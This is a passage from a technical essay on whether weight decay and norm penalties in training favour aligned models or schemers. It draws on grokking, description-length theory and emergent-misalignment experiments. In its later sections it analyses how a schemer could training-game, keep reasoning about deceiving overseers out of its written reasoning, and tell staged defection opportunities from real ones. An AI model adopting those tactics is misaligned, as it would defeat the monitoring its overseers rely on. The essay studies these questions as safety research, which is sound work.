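which is 3 at x = 0 and 1.5 at x = 1, but rises to 3.12 in between. If the newcomer takes over the first 1 per cent of the work, it adds about 0.07 and saves the old circuit only 0.02. Weight decay therefore pushes it back towards zero until its share passes one ninth. At L = 2 the total falls steadily from the start, and there is no such barrier.

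If a new circuit needs a fraction c of the established circuit's squared norm, it must reach a share of c³/(1 + c³) before the penalty starts to favour it. If it needs a tenth of the squared norm, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, which random starting weights could easily exceed. If it needs only 1 per cent less than the established circuit, the threshold is 49 per cent. Grokking is close to the first case. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that networks that had memorised modular arithmetic had 7.5 to 28.5 times the squared norm they had after grokking. If an aligned model and a schemer differ only slightly in norm, the threshold for switching to the lower-norm model could be close to its maximum of 50 per cent.

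### The slow drift towards a smaller norm

Boursier and colleagues explain why the switch comes so late. In their theorem, the network first fits the data and then drifts, over a time of order 1/λ, along the set of equally good solutions. If τ = λt is time measured on this slow scale, the drift obeys

dw/dτ = −P(w)w,

where −w is the pull of weight decay and P(w) keeps only the part of it along which the loss stays flat.

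In one of their experiments, the drift led to a simpler solution. They hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 table built from three underlying patterns and trained a model to fill them in. The model soon fitted the visible entries using many patterns, but got the hidden entries wrong. After a long delay, all but three of the patterns began to fade, and the model eventually recovered the original table. The model built each pattern by multiplying two sets of weights, so this is the L = 2 case with unequal costs, in which a penalty on squared weights can eliminate patterns that are not needed to fit the data.

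The theorem doesn't guarantee that the drift will reach the solution with the smallest norm. The drift can stop at a local minimum, such as an established circuit at L = 3, where every small step along the set of good solutions increases the norm. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy on new data, though Boursier and colleagues make the usual observation that smaller norms often go with better generalisation.

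Experiments agree with the predicted timescale. In 293 training runs, Truong, Truong and colleagues found that the delay between memorising and generalising was inversely proportional to both λ and the learning rate η. They derive a delay of the order of

(1 / (ηλ)) × log(squared norm after memorising / squared norm after grokking).

At ηλ = 0.001, the measured norm ratios give about 2,000 to 3,400 steps. At ηλ = 0.00000001, which some reinforcement learning recipes use, the same formula gives 200 to 340 million steps, far more than those runs last. This extrapolates from tiny networks, and large models have many more circuits competing at once, but a change in decay of five orders of magnitude should matter more than these differences.

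### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without any weight decay, so decay cannot be the whole explanation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attribute the usual failure to grok without decay to rounding errors. After a network has fitted its data, scaling up the logits is the quickest way to lower the cross-entropy loss, and training soon does little else. The correct answer's logit eventually exceeds the others by so much that 32-bit rounding removes their contribution to the softmax sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, most of the useful gradient disappears, and learning stops before the network has generalised.

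Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function used to compute probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked modular addition, modular multiplication and a third standard task without weight decay, while their norms rose substantially. In a second experiment, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the logits, and the networks generalised quickly, without a long period of memorising. On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue, and it need not be selecting the lower-norm circuit.

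*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation. A network with large initial weights at first behaves almost like a linear model. Its internal features hardly change, and it can fit the data in this "lazy" phase without learning anything general. Grokking happens when the features start to change. Weight decay may speed up this transition, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay and ended with larger norms than they started with.

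Experiments that control the norm directly give mixed results. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the weights after every step to hold the total norm at a chosen value. The networks grokked at every norm tested, but took about 19 times as long at the largest as at the smallest. A smaller norm therefore sped up grokking, at least in networks without normalisation layers, but no particular norm was necessary. Reproducing another network's norm was not sufficient for grokking either. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) made 15 networks match, epoch by epoch, the norms of networks that had received an extra training signal about the structure of the task. None of the 15 generalised, even though one followed the norm of a network that had grokked twice as fast as usual.

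Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without decay makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has its own, weaker preference for efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This fits the evidence that decay usually speeds up grokking but is not always required. Decay may also help keep a general solution in place. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks trained without decay grokked and later lost the ability to generalise, whereas a version trained with λ = 0.01 remained stable.

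These results still support the modest claim that, with limited data and ordinary cross-entropy loss, adding weight decay often determines whether a small network keeps memorising or switches to a general circuit. It is less clear whether efficiency is the reason, because decay affects logit size, learning speed and norm all at once.

### From memorising to scheming

If a schemer's extra reasoning takes additional weights, the schemer corresponds to the memorising circuit in the theory of circuit efficiency, and enough training should replace it. The two cases differ in three important ways.

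Developers can make memorising as inefficient as they like by adding examples, but more examples need not increase a schemer's parameter norm. A schemer already behaves well on any new training episode, because it works out what its trainers want and does it. In this respect it resembles the generalising circuit. If the aligned model also handles new episodes without change, both norms stay constant as the data grow, and there is no critical dataset size at which the aligned model becomes more efficient than the schemer. More data could even favour the schemer if they show that the intended goal is more complicated than it first seemed.

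Some data might force a schemer to use more machinery. Developers can include fake opportunities to defect, each slightly more convincing than the last, and a schemer that wants to recognise a real one would need a better detector each time. But a schemer can also decide to wait for overwhelming evidence, which might require very little extra machinery.

Varma and colleagues mention an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who trained transformers on a task that they could do either by reading the answer from the prompt or by recalling it from their weights. Without weight decay, the networks gradually switched from reading to recalling, but with it, reading from the prompt remained strong. If goals behave similarly, weight decay would favour models that infer their trainers' wishes from context over models that store those wishes in their weights. A schemer infers its trainers' wishes this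 way, but so does an aligned model whose goal is to find out what its developers want and do it.

A schemer shares most of its circuits with an aligned model, and the two might differ only in which goal the planner receives. In the modular addition network, by contrast, the general circuit uses five frequencies and the memorising circuit is spread over the others, so training can shrink the memorising circuit while strengthening the general one.

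Sharing changes the calculation for L = 3. Let the signal pass through two shared weights u and v, and then through one of two goal weights, g₁ for the intended goal and g₂ for the schemer's. The model performs well when

uv(g₁ + g₂) = 1.

With only one goal, the smallest squared norm is 3, as before. With two equally strong goals, it is 3 × (1/2)^(1/3), or about 2.38. Splitting the work therefore lowers the squared norm here, whereas it raised the squared norm from 3 to 3.78 when the circuits were entirely separate. The two goals compete only through the final weight, so the penalty affects them as it would two circuits with L = 1, and it favors a mixture as long as the planner can pursue both goals at once.

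Varma and colleagues note a related limit of their theory. Modular arithmetic has two well-separated clusters of circuits with nothing in between, so the switch is sharp. Networks that do realistic tasks combine many circuits with different efficiencies, and a mixture of motives may have many intermediate forms.

Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss, so training continues to strengthen the general circuit even after the network has memorised every answer. But if every attempt at a task earns the full reward, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the average gets no signal to update the weights. Weight decay then shrinks the weights behind every motive by the same fraction, which does not favour one motive over another.

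That alone would not prevent selection. The theorem by Boursier and colleagues covers losses that can reach their minimum, where the gradient is also zero. The drift continues because any step away from the set of perfect solutions raises the loss slightly, and the gradient corrects it. But reinforcement learning estimates the reward from a limited number of attempts. If decay raises the chance of a mistake from one in a billion to one in a million, a run of a few thousand episodes will almost certainly contain no failures, so the gradient will not correct the change. Once failures become common enough to matter, the gradient strengthens the circuits that produced the successful attempts. In a chain of several weights, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the others, so circuits that are already strong receive most of the gradient. If the model was a schemer when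 decay began to weaken it, these strong circuits are mostly the schemer's.

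## What a small norm measures: program length, computation or neither

In the grokking experiments, researchers measured how much norm each circuit used. Nobody has done this for an aligned model and a schemer, so both sides of the argument rely on general views about which functions need a large norm. If a small norm corresponds to a short program, weight decay favors the schemer, whose goal can be simple. If it corresponds to little computation, weight decay disfavors the schemer, which has to do more reasoning before it acts. Theorists have found some support for each view in different kinds of network, but experiments on small networks fit neither.

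### A short program that runs for a long time

A program that finds the smallest factor of a number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on takes only a few lines to write, so its description length is tiny. But it can do a lot of computation, trying up to ten billion candidates for a 20-digit number. A boolean circuit can't repeat a step, so a circuit that worked the same way would need separate gates for every candidate, and all of them would count towards its size.

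However, a small circuit can always be described fairly briefly by listing its gates. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, since there are three types of gate and each takes input from at most two others. Specifying one of these circuits takes at most T × log₂(3T²) bits, or about 21,500 bits for 1,000 gates. A penalty on computation therefore also limits description length, but not the other way around.

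A schemer that stores a simple goal and works out in every episode what its trainers want is like a short program that finds a number's factors. An aligned model that stores a detailed goal and acts on it directly is more like a printed table of factors, which takes longer to write down but is quicker to use.

### The weights as a message

The oldest link between norm and description length treats the weights as a message. Suppose a sender transmits a trained network one weight at a time, using a code that the receiver already knows. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on a value that has probability p. If both parties expect the weights to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the sender rounds each weight to a multiple of t, then a weight w takes about

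log₂(σ√(2π) / t) + w² / (2σ² ln 2) bits.

The first term is the same for every weight, so the message length is a constant plus a multiple of the squared norm. A weight of size σ takes 0.72 bits more than a weight of zero, and a weight of size 3σ takes 6.5 bits more.

The loss fits into the same picture. Once the receiver has the network, the sender only needs to transmit corrections to its predictions, and the cross-entropy loss measures how long those corrections are. With n training examples and an average loss of F, the whole transmission has length

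n F(w) + ‖w‖² / (2σ²) + constant

in units of about 1.44 bits. Dividing by n gives the L2 objective with λ = 1/(nσ²). In Bayesian terms, minimising this objective finds the most probable weights given the data, for someone who expected Gaussian weights before seeing any.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) presents this derivation and treats the squared norm as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. That step uses a theorem about symbols drawn independently from one distribution, which the weights of a trained network are not. For example, a million weights that all equal 0.5 have a very short description, but the Gaussian code uses the same number of bits for each of them. The length of the Gaussian message is therefore only an upper bound on the length of the network's shortest description, and it can be far above it.

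The original proposal aimed to limit the information in the weights more than their size. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted the noise level during training. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise carries little information, because its later digits don't matter. The squared penalty is the special case in which the noise level is fixed in advance.

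The Gaussian reading also fits current practice badly. With ten trillion training examples and λ = 0.1, the formula λ = 1/(nσ²) gives σ = 0.000001. Under that prior, weights would be about a millionth in size, but typical weights are thousands of times larger. AdamW doesn't minimise this objective anyway.

### Program length in looped networks

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a much tighter link for looped networks, which run the same block of layers again and again. In Musat's version, the network also gains one more slot of working memory on each pass, so it can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a small number δ. Let K be the description length of the function that the network computes. The theorem states that the smallest norm of any such network satisfies

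smallest ‖w‖² / δ² ~ K / log₂ K,

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The left side is the squared norm in units of δ², so one can read it as a number of minimal weights, meaning weights of size δ.

One half of the proof shows that a network with a small norm has a short description. If the squared norm is n units, at most n weights are non-zero. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero does nothing, and deleting such neurons leaves at most about n. A list of the non-zero weights then describes the network. Each entry takes log₂ n bits to identify the neuron the weight reads from, plus a few more bits for the weight's value and its place in the list. A fixed program can read the list and simulate the network, so K is at most about n log₂ n.

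The other half shows that a function with a short description has a network with a small norm. Musat takes the shortest program for the function and hides it in a square grid of weights with b rows and b columns, where every entry is 0 or δ. Only the k entries equal to δ add to the norm, and the information lies in their positions. There are at least (b²/k)^k ways to place k entries in b² cells, so the grid can hold

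k × log₂(b²/k) bits.

The network reads one cell of the grid on each pass, copies the program into its memory and runs it on a built-in interpreter. The interpreter's size doesn't depend on the program, so if the program is long enough, each non-zero weight carries almost log₂ K bits.

The theorem needs fixed precision because a single weight with unlimited digits could store a whole program. This assumption is realistic because computers store weights in a fixed number of bits.

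### How much the theorem can distinguish

For a function with a description length of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, the formula gives 1,048,576 / 20, or about 52,400 minimal weights. Adding 1,000 bits adds only about 46 more. By the same formula, the 50 bits that Carlsmith thought a schemer might save with an easier goal correspond to about two minimal weights.

The theorem doesn't support comparisons this fine. The first half of the proof bounds K by about n log₂ n, and solving n log₂ n = 2²⁰ gives n = 65,536, which is 13,000 more than the 52,400 from the formula. The theorem treats the two expressions as equivalent because their ratio approaches 1 as K grows. Musat's recipe for the grid uses about 386,500 non-zero weights at this size. The circuitry that reads the grid adds about 23,600 weights of size 1, each of which counts as 10,000 minimal weights if δ = 0.01. Even for a program of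 2⁴⁰ bits, the grid alone needs twice as many weights as the formula gives. A better recipe might exist, but the theorem doesn't rule out that a schemer with a slightly shorter description needs a slightly larger norm.

The smallest network is also very slow. At 2²⁰ bits the grid has 2,622 rows and 2,622 columns, so the network needs about 6.9 million passes just to read its own program. Norm matches program length only if there is no limit on how long the network can run.

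Musat stresses that the result concerns the smallest norm any network could have, not the norms of the networks that training produces. Musat also shows that adding a norm penalty to the loss yields a nearly optimal compression of the training data, but only at the global optimum and with a penalty strength matched to the task's complexity.

A different argument for simplicity is that random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones, so training probably ends at a simple one. Musat's partial results count against extending the theorem to this argument. Musat considers looped networks of increasing size whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, almost none of these networks has a small norm. If it stays finite, almost none of them ever produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the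 large-norm networks in the first case might still favour short programs.

These results also bear on the rule that each extra bit of description halves a model's probability. Under that rule, a 50-bit advantage makes a schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely. If each extra minimal weight halved the probability instead, the same advantage would make the schemer only about five times as likely, taking the formula at face value. Musat points out that a rule of this second kind can't be a probability distribution, because the probabilities of all functions would add up to infinity.

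The theorem helps explain why networks with small norms generalise. If such a network fits all its training data, Musat's bound limits its error rate on new examples to roughly its description length divided by the number of training examples. The bound applies to examples from the same distribution as the training data, and a schemer does well on those too.

### Computation when each layer runs once

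In an ordinary network, each layer has its own weights and runs once per input. Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, and relates a measure of their parameters to circuit size. A simplified version of the measure is

R = sum over all weights of |wᵢ| × (how strongly the output responds to wᵢ).

Suppose one deletes connections at random, keeps those with larger terms more often, and scales up the survivors to compensate. To first order, the output then changes by about ε if roughly R²/ε² connections remain, however many there were to start with. For example, a network with a million connections whose terms are all 0.000001 has R = 1. About 100 connections are enough to reproduce its output with an error of 0.1. Each remaining connection needs only a modest number of gates, so a network with a small R has a small circuit that does nearly the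 same thing. (The full proof requires a more complicated measure.)

Jacot also converts circuits into networks, replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. Each replacement needs only a few neurons, so R grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates. But turning a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest one. If the smallest circuit has a million gates, the guarantee allows a trillion. Any difference in circuit size between a schemer and an aligned model would fall well inside this range. Jacot suspects that the gap is much smaller for functions built from smooth parts.

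The results apply to functions that are hard to approximate, meaning that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Language modelling seems to qualify. Jacot estimates that halving its error would take about 2¹⁸ (260,000) times as many gates, based on how slowly the test error of language models falls as they train on more data.

A weight that hardly affects the output adds almost nothing to R but adds as much to the squared norm as any other weight of the same size. Splitting one weight equally among ten leaves R the same but reduces their squared norm to a tenth.

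The squared norm also depends less on a signal's strength in deeper networks. By the earlier formula for chains of weights, L·s^(2/L), a signal at a hundredth of full strength in a chain of 50 needs 83 per cent of the squared norm of a full-strength signal. In deep networks without residual connections, the squared norm therefore mostly reflects how many separate signals pass through all the layers, which Jacot describes as a notion of rank. Residual connections weaken this effect because a signal can skip layers. A neuron that reads from the running total and writes back to it is a chain of two, so its smallest squared norm is 2s, which is proportional to its strength, as in R. But plain L2 does not account for how much the output depends on that neuron, and it counts scale-invariant matrices, whose size has no effect on the output.

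R also limits how sharply the output can change. If the inputs range from 0 to 1, an output that jumps by 1 when an input moves by 0.001 requires an R of at least 1,000, even if the rule is a single comparison. This might matter for schemers, which need to switch abruptly from good behaviour to defection once the evidence passes some threshold. The effect may be smaller for language models, because two texts that differ by one word can have very different representations inside the network.

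Jacot has not shown that training minimises R, and describes the result as a first step towards proving that networks implicitly minimise circuit size.

### Networks that lose a perfect solution

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether common penalties preserve a simple and correct solution. They used six tasks in which a network predicts the next symbol of a string that follows strict rules. For each task, they started from a small recurrent network that already solved it perfectly, giving every possible next symbol its true probability.

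They then searched for better networks with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the variants with the best objective. The objective was the loss plus one of three penalties: L1 (the sum of the absolute weights), L2 or the network's description length. They computed the description length by encoding the network's units, connections and weights in bits, with each weight written as a fraction. In a fourth condition, they used no penalty but capped the description length at three times that of the starting network.

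The table shows by how many per cent the final network's test loss exceeded the lowest possible loss.

| Task | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Some a's, then as many b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
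| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A tiny fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

L2 didn't keep the networks simple either. The starting network for matched parentheses had a description length of 113 bits, which stayed the same under the description-length penalty but rose to 1,140 under L2. Since the encoding counts units and connections as well as weights, the L2 network was probably not a smaller circuit than the original.

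When the researchers allowed only the weights to change, the loss with L2 stayed within 0.1 per cent of the optimum on the two counting tasks. The gap was still 11.2 per cent on parentheses with brackets and 39.3 per cent on the English fragment. They also trained three of the starting networks by gradient descent. The final gaps were 0.3, 2.1 and 4.4 per cent with L2, and 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0 per cent without a penalty.

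These results are weaker evidence about reward ties than they appear. Any L2 penalty moves a network slightly away from a perfect solution, and the gradient descent runs used a strong penalty, with λ = 1. In the genetic search, many final networks fitted the training sample better than the true rule did, because a finite sample contains accidental patterns. On parentheses with brackets, the L2 network's training loss was 5.9 per cent below the true rule's. So part of the drift is overfitting that L2 failed to prevent. The networks were also tiny, and each setting used one random seed.

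An earlier experiment comes closer to a tie in training loss. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built a recurrent network by hand that recognises strings of a's followed by equally many b's, whatever their length. They compared it with the best of 3,360 networks trained on the same task, which had trained on strings with at most 21 a's and began to make mistakes at 73. The two had the same training loss to three digits. With an L2 penalty of 0.1, the lowest objective near the hand-built network was 37,200, compared with 42.3 near the trained one. The description-length objective instead favoured the hand-built network, at 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the trained one.

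The hand-built network has a large norm because counting exactly requires it to hold its internal gates fully open or fully shut, which takes weights of 127 or more. Its rule is simple to write down, but because of the large norm, L2 regularisation favoured a flawed network that had a longer description and failed outside its training data. The L2 penalty therefore need not favour the simpler of two rules, even when both fit the data equally well.

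A small number can also carry more information than a large one. Abudy and colleagues compare a weight of 0.1 (1/10) with one of 0.02234 (1,117/50,000). The first has a shorter description, but its square is 20 times as large. In principle, a number below 1 can store a list of any length in its digits. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent would probably never find such weights, and Musat excludes them by using fixed precision.

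### Search under a fixed budget

The argument that a schemer can be simple depends on the idea that training favours planners, models that store a goal and search for ways to achieve it. A search has a short description because it can replace a long list of rules for what to do in each situation. The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that this compression has little value in deep learning.

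Human programmers like short programs because they save them time, and for most problems the shortest program is some form of search, such as sorting a list by shuffling it until it is in order. A neural network's architecture, by contrast, fixes the amount of computation before training. The essay's example is a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent looks for the parameters that make the best use of this budget. Computation used to compare candidate plans is not available for better direct rules, and training doesn't reward the network for a shorter description. In the discussion below the essay, the author says that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed while it selects for a low L2 norm.

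The essay allows for exceptions. A network may have to search in a randomly generated maze, which has few patterns to learn. The essay's conclusion also applies only to processes that evaluate many candidates, and a network could pursue a goal without doing that, as a thermostat does.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that this definition of search is too narrow. A general problem-solver can break a problem into parts and reuse methods that work on many problems, which takes much less computation than trying every plan. If this broader kind of search is efficient, a fixed budget is no longer an argument against it, and the same planner could serve many goals.

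Another commenter argued that simple behaviours occupy more of parameter space, so gradient descent is more likely to land on them. The author replied that gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, not functions with a short description. If the model is just a square matrix, some simple behaviours do occupy more of parameter space than others, but almost every random matrix has an inverse and no description shorter than a list of its entries. The pressure towards a short description is vanishingly small in that case.

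The author also thought Hubinger's merged-task construction would probably work for the L2 norm as it does for circuit size. Merging the tasks doesn't change which network ranks best, whatever the ranking, so a norm penalty would offer no better guarantee against deception than a circuit-size penalty.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) gives another reason to doubt that training finds the simplest solution. It argues that gradient descent learns whichever small circuit reduces the loss most easily, then adds another. Suppose a solution depends on 20 yes-or-no parameters. Guessing them all at once takes about a million tries, but if each half is useful by itself, the halves can be guessed separately in about 2,000. Training would therefore favour a combination of separately useful parts over a simpler algorithm that works only when complete.

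In one experiment, a network trained on images that contained both a digit and a pattern, either of which was enough to give the right answer, learned to use both at comparable speeds. If motives form in the same way, a model might learn several partial reasons for behaving well, and the final mixture would depend on which were easiest to learn at each stage. A greedy process could build a schemer only if most of the schemer's parts were already useful for something else.

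The 2022 essay on inner search assumes a fixed computation budget, which many models no longer have. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use more computation on harder problems, and reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards it for planning well.

### Which costs of scheming the norm reflects

Suppose one step of a schemer's extra reasoning needs weights with a squared norm of q. In a single pass through an ordinary network, T steps in a row need T sets of weights in different layers, so the total is

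T × q.

If the network instead reuses the same layers, the same weights can carry out every step, so the total stays at q no matter how many steps there are. If the task already requires those weights, the reasoning adds nothing to the total.

Written reasoning reuses weights much as repeated layers do, because the same weights produce every word. Musat treats it as a form of looping and cites proofs that it lets a transformer run any program. A model that writes ten more paragraphs about whether its overseers are watching takes longer, but its norm stays the same. Much of the reasoning that Carlsmith counts against schemers can be written out, including the decision to training-game and the check for a real opportunity to defect. The models in *Training Natural Schemers* did much of their reasoning about oversight in writing.

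In a single pass, the norm penalty does apply to such reasoning. If a model infers that its overseers would retrain it and then needs to recall what they reward, it has to store what they reward in a later layer than the inference. If it also uses that fact early in the pass, it may need a second copy. The added penalty is still small. At the sizes in the earlier break-even example, ten steps with 1,000 weights each would add 0.00005, which equals the loss from one failed episode in 20,000.

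The simple-goal argument is strongest for models that reason in writing. A schemer of this kind must store only its goal, a tendency to consider its overseers, and any knowledge about traps that it wouldn't have learned anyway. But an aligned model can likewise store only the instruction to find out what its developers want, and work out the rest in writing. The remaining difference is a goal pointer that may amount to a couple of minimal weights.

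Overseers can read written reasoning, however, so if developers penalise plans to deceive them, a schemer has a reason to leave that part of its reasoning unwritten. Unwritten reasoning within one forward pass needs weights in successive layers, which would bring back some of the extra norm, though not necessarily all of it. Each pass can also read activations from earlier passes, so a model could spread an unwritten calculation over many words and reuse the same weights.

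The check for an opportunity to defect is probably the hardest part of scheming to add without increasing the parameter norm. A schemer can check in writing, but it still has to store what distinguishes a real opportunity from a staged one. It may also need a sharp threshold between the two, and both Jacot's measure and the hand-built counting network suggest that sharp distinctions can require large weights even when the rule is short.

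## Experiments on norm pressure and behaviour outside the training data

Theory does not settle whether an aligned model or a schemer would have the smaller norm. Researchers can still test how a norm penalty affects behaviour by training models on data that several rules fit equally well, varying the penalty, and seeing which rule each model follows on inputs where the rules disagree. The closest experiment to this used strings of brackets. Less direct evidence comes from studies of language models that become harmful in general after learning one kind of harmful answer, and from studies of models with hidden triggers.

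### Bracket strings that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nested rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened, as in ordinary arithmetic. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could label all of them correctly using either rule.

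The 1,000 test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested. The equal-count rule labels them all true, and the nested rule labels them all false. Li and colleagues scored each model by the share of test strings it labelled false, so 0 per cent indicates the equal-count rule and 100 per cent the nested rule.

Some models scored about 55 per cent because they followed a third rule, which labels a string true if its first symbol is an opening bracket. This rule mislabels half of the false strings in the training data, yet these models were at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings of the kind they had trained on. They must have contained some other computation that overrode the rule on familiar kinds of string but not on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule survives in a vestigial circuit, which the network learned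 early and no longer needs.

The models had one, two or three layers and were trained with a weight decay coefficient λ of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Each combination had 30 models, which differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data and their number of attention heads.

| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay (either value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 follow first-symbol, the rest equal-count | All 60 follow equal-count |
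| 2 | Lean towards nested | Lean towards nested more reliably |
| 3 | Widely spread | Shift towards equal-count |

The one-layer result supports the view that weight decay removes circuits that training does not use. The first-symbol circuit visibly affected behaviour only outside the training data, as a schemer's defection routine would. Most one-layer models seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase during training, and those trained with weight decay always left it.

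It is less clear how decay did this. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.001, AdamW-style decay would shrink an unused weight by less than 10 per cent even with one step for each of the million training examples, which is far too little to erase a circuit. A plain L2 penalty would act much faster on such weights, because Adam would rescale its gradient. Decay may also have acted earlier, while the two rules were still competing.

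With the same data and penalty, decay pushed two-layer models towards the nested rule and three-layer models towards equal-count, so it does not consistently favour either of the two rules that fit the data. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the model's settings. Decay made a rule more likely but did not guarantee it. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data moved the score by more than 90 percentage points, and only three of the 270 transformers followed the nested rule on every test string.

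In many of the deeper models, some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier symbols the model reads, picked out the places where a string broke the nesting condition. Models with such heads usually followed the nested rule. One type of head became more common with decay, but when the researchers flattened the attention patterns in models with that type, the models followed the nested rule more closely. Decay therefore did not simply reduce the networks to the parts that carried out their rule, since it encouraged a component that worked against that rule.

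### Broad and narrow misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers from one field can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the broad change comes more easily than the narrow one. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions unrelated to medicine.

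Teaching the model to give bad advice only on medical questions was surprisingly hard. Training it on a mix of bad medical advice and good advice on other subjects made it broadly misaligned even when the bad advice was only a sixth of the data. Cutting the bad advice to a twelfth prevented this, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

They succeeded by adding a second penalty to the loss, based on KL divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities for the next word differ from another's. The penalty grew whenever the fine-tuned model's answers on other subjects departed from those of the original chat model. The narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

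To compare the broad and narrow versions, the researchers trained both in three forms, each a small change at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One was a steering vector, which adds the same list of numbers to the activations for every input. The other two were LoRA adapters of different sizes.

The researchers measured efficiency by scaling each trained change up or down and recording the training loss at every size. This resembles the circuit efficiency used to explain grokking, but uses loss instead of output size. The narrow versions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad versions' lowest.

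They measured stability by adding noise. If x is the learned change, they replaced it with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the norm stays the same for every ε and only the direction changes. The narrow versions' loss rose faster at every noise level. Finally, the researchers removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the bad medical advice. The model became broadly misaligned again, with the steering vector and with the adapters.

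The broad versions have lower training loss, so this is not a clean tie, and gradient descent on the loss alone could turn a narrow model into a broad one without any norm penalty. Rescaling a change after training also does not show what a stronger penalty would have done during training. The narrow models had to satisfy the KL penalty as well as fit the medical data, which may explain part of their higher loss.

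### Why the broad version fits better

In an online discussion of the work, a commenter asked why a model that is harmful about everything would do better on medical advice than one that is harmful only about medicine. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to detect medical questions and sometimes gets this wrong. The loss penalizes a confident mistake far more than a mediocre guess, so a few such errors can outweigh many good answers.

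Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.6 when the detector works and 0.001 when it fails, for losses of 0.51 and 6.91. With a failure rate f, the narrow model's average loss is

0.51 + 6.40f,

which exceeds 0.69 once f is above about 3 per cent. At 5 per cent it is 0.83, although the narrow model does better on 95 per cent of the questions.

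The commenter doubted that the detector would fail so often, because language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical, and a model in doubt could err towards yes without becoming harmful about everything. The commenter suggested instead that training finds a good version of a simple policy quickly but spends longer on poor versions of a complicated one. The researcher had called the misfiring explanation a hypothesis, and the discussion didn't settle the question. Measuring the narrow model's loss on each medical answer would help, since misfires should produce a small group of very large losses.

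Another commenter thought the result less surprising, because the model that wrote the bad advice had been following a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and a trained model might easily pick up that disposition. In this commenter's experience, models learn a change of personality from less data than an arbitrary rule like "do this only when X". That would count against a schemer whose defection depends on a separate rule about being watched. But the commenter added that some personalities, such as that of a training-gaming model, produce conditional behaviour by themselves. A schemer of that kind would not need the separate rule.

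### A norm counted from a pretrained model

In fine-tuning, the relevant norm is often that of the change from the pretrained weights w₀,

‖w − w₀‖,

because weight decay on an adapter acts only on the adapter. A change can be small if it makes use of something the model already represents strongly.

A toy example turns the medical case into an exact tie. Let a₁ be a weight that reads a signal present in every question, with strength 3, and a₂ a weight that reads a signal present only in medical questions, with strength 1. The model gives the bad medical advice perfectly when

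3a₁ + a₂ = 1.

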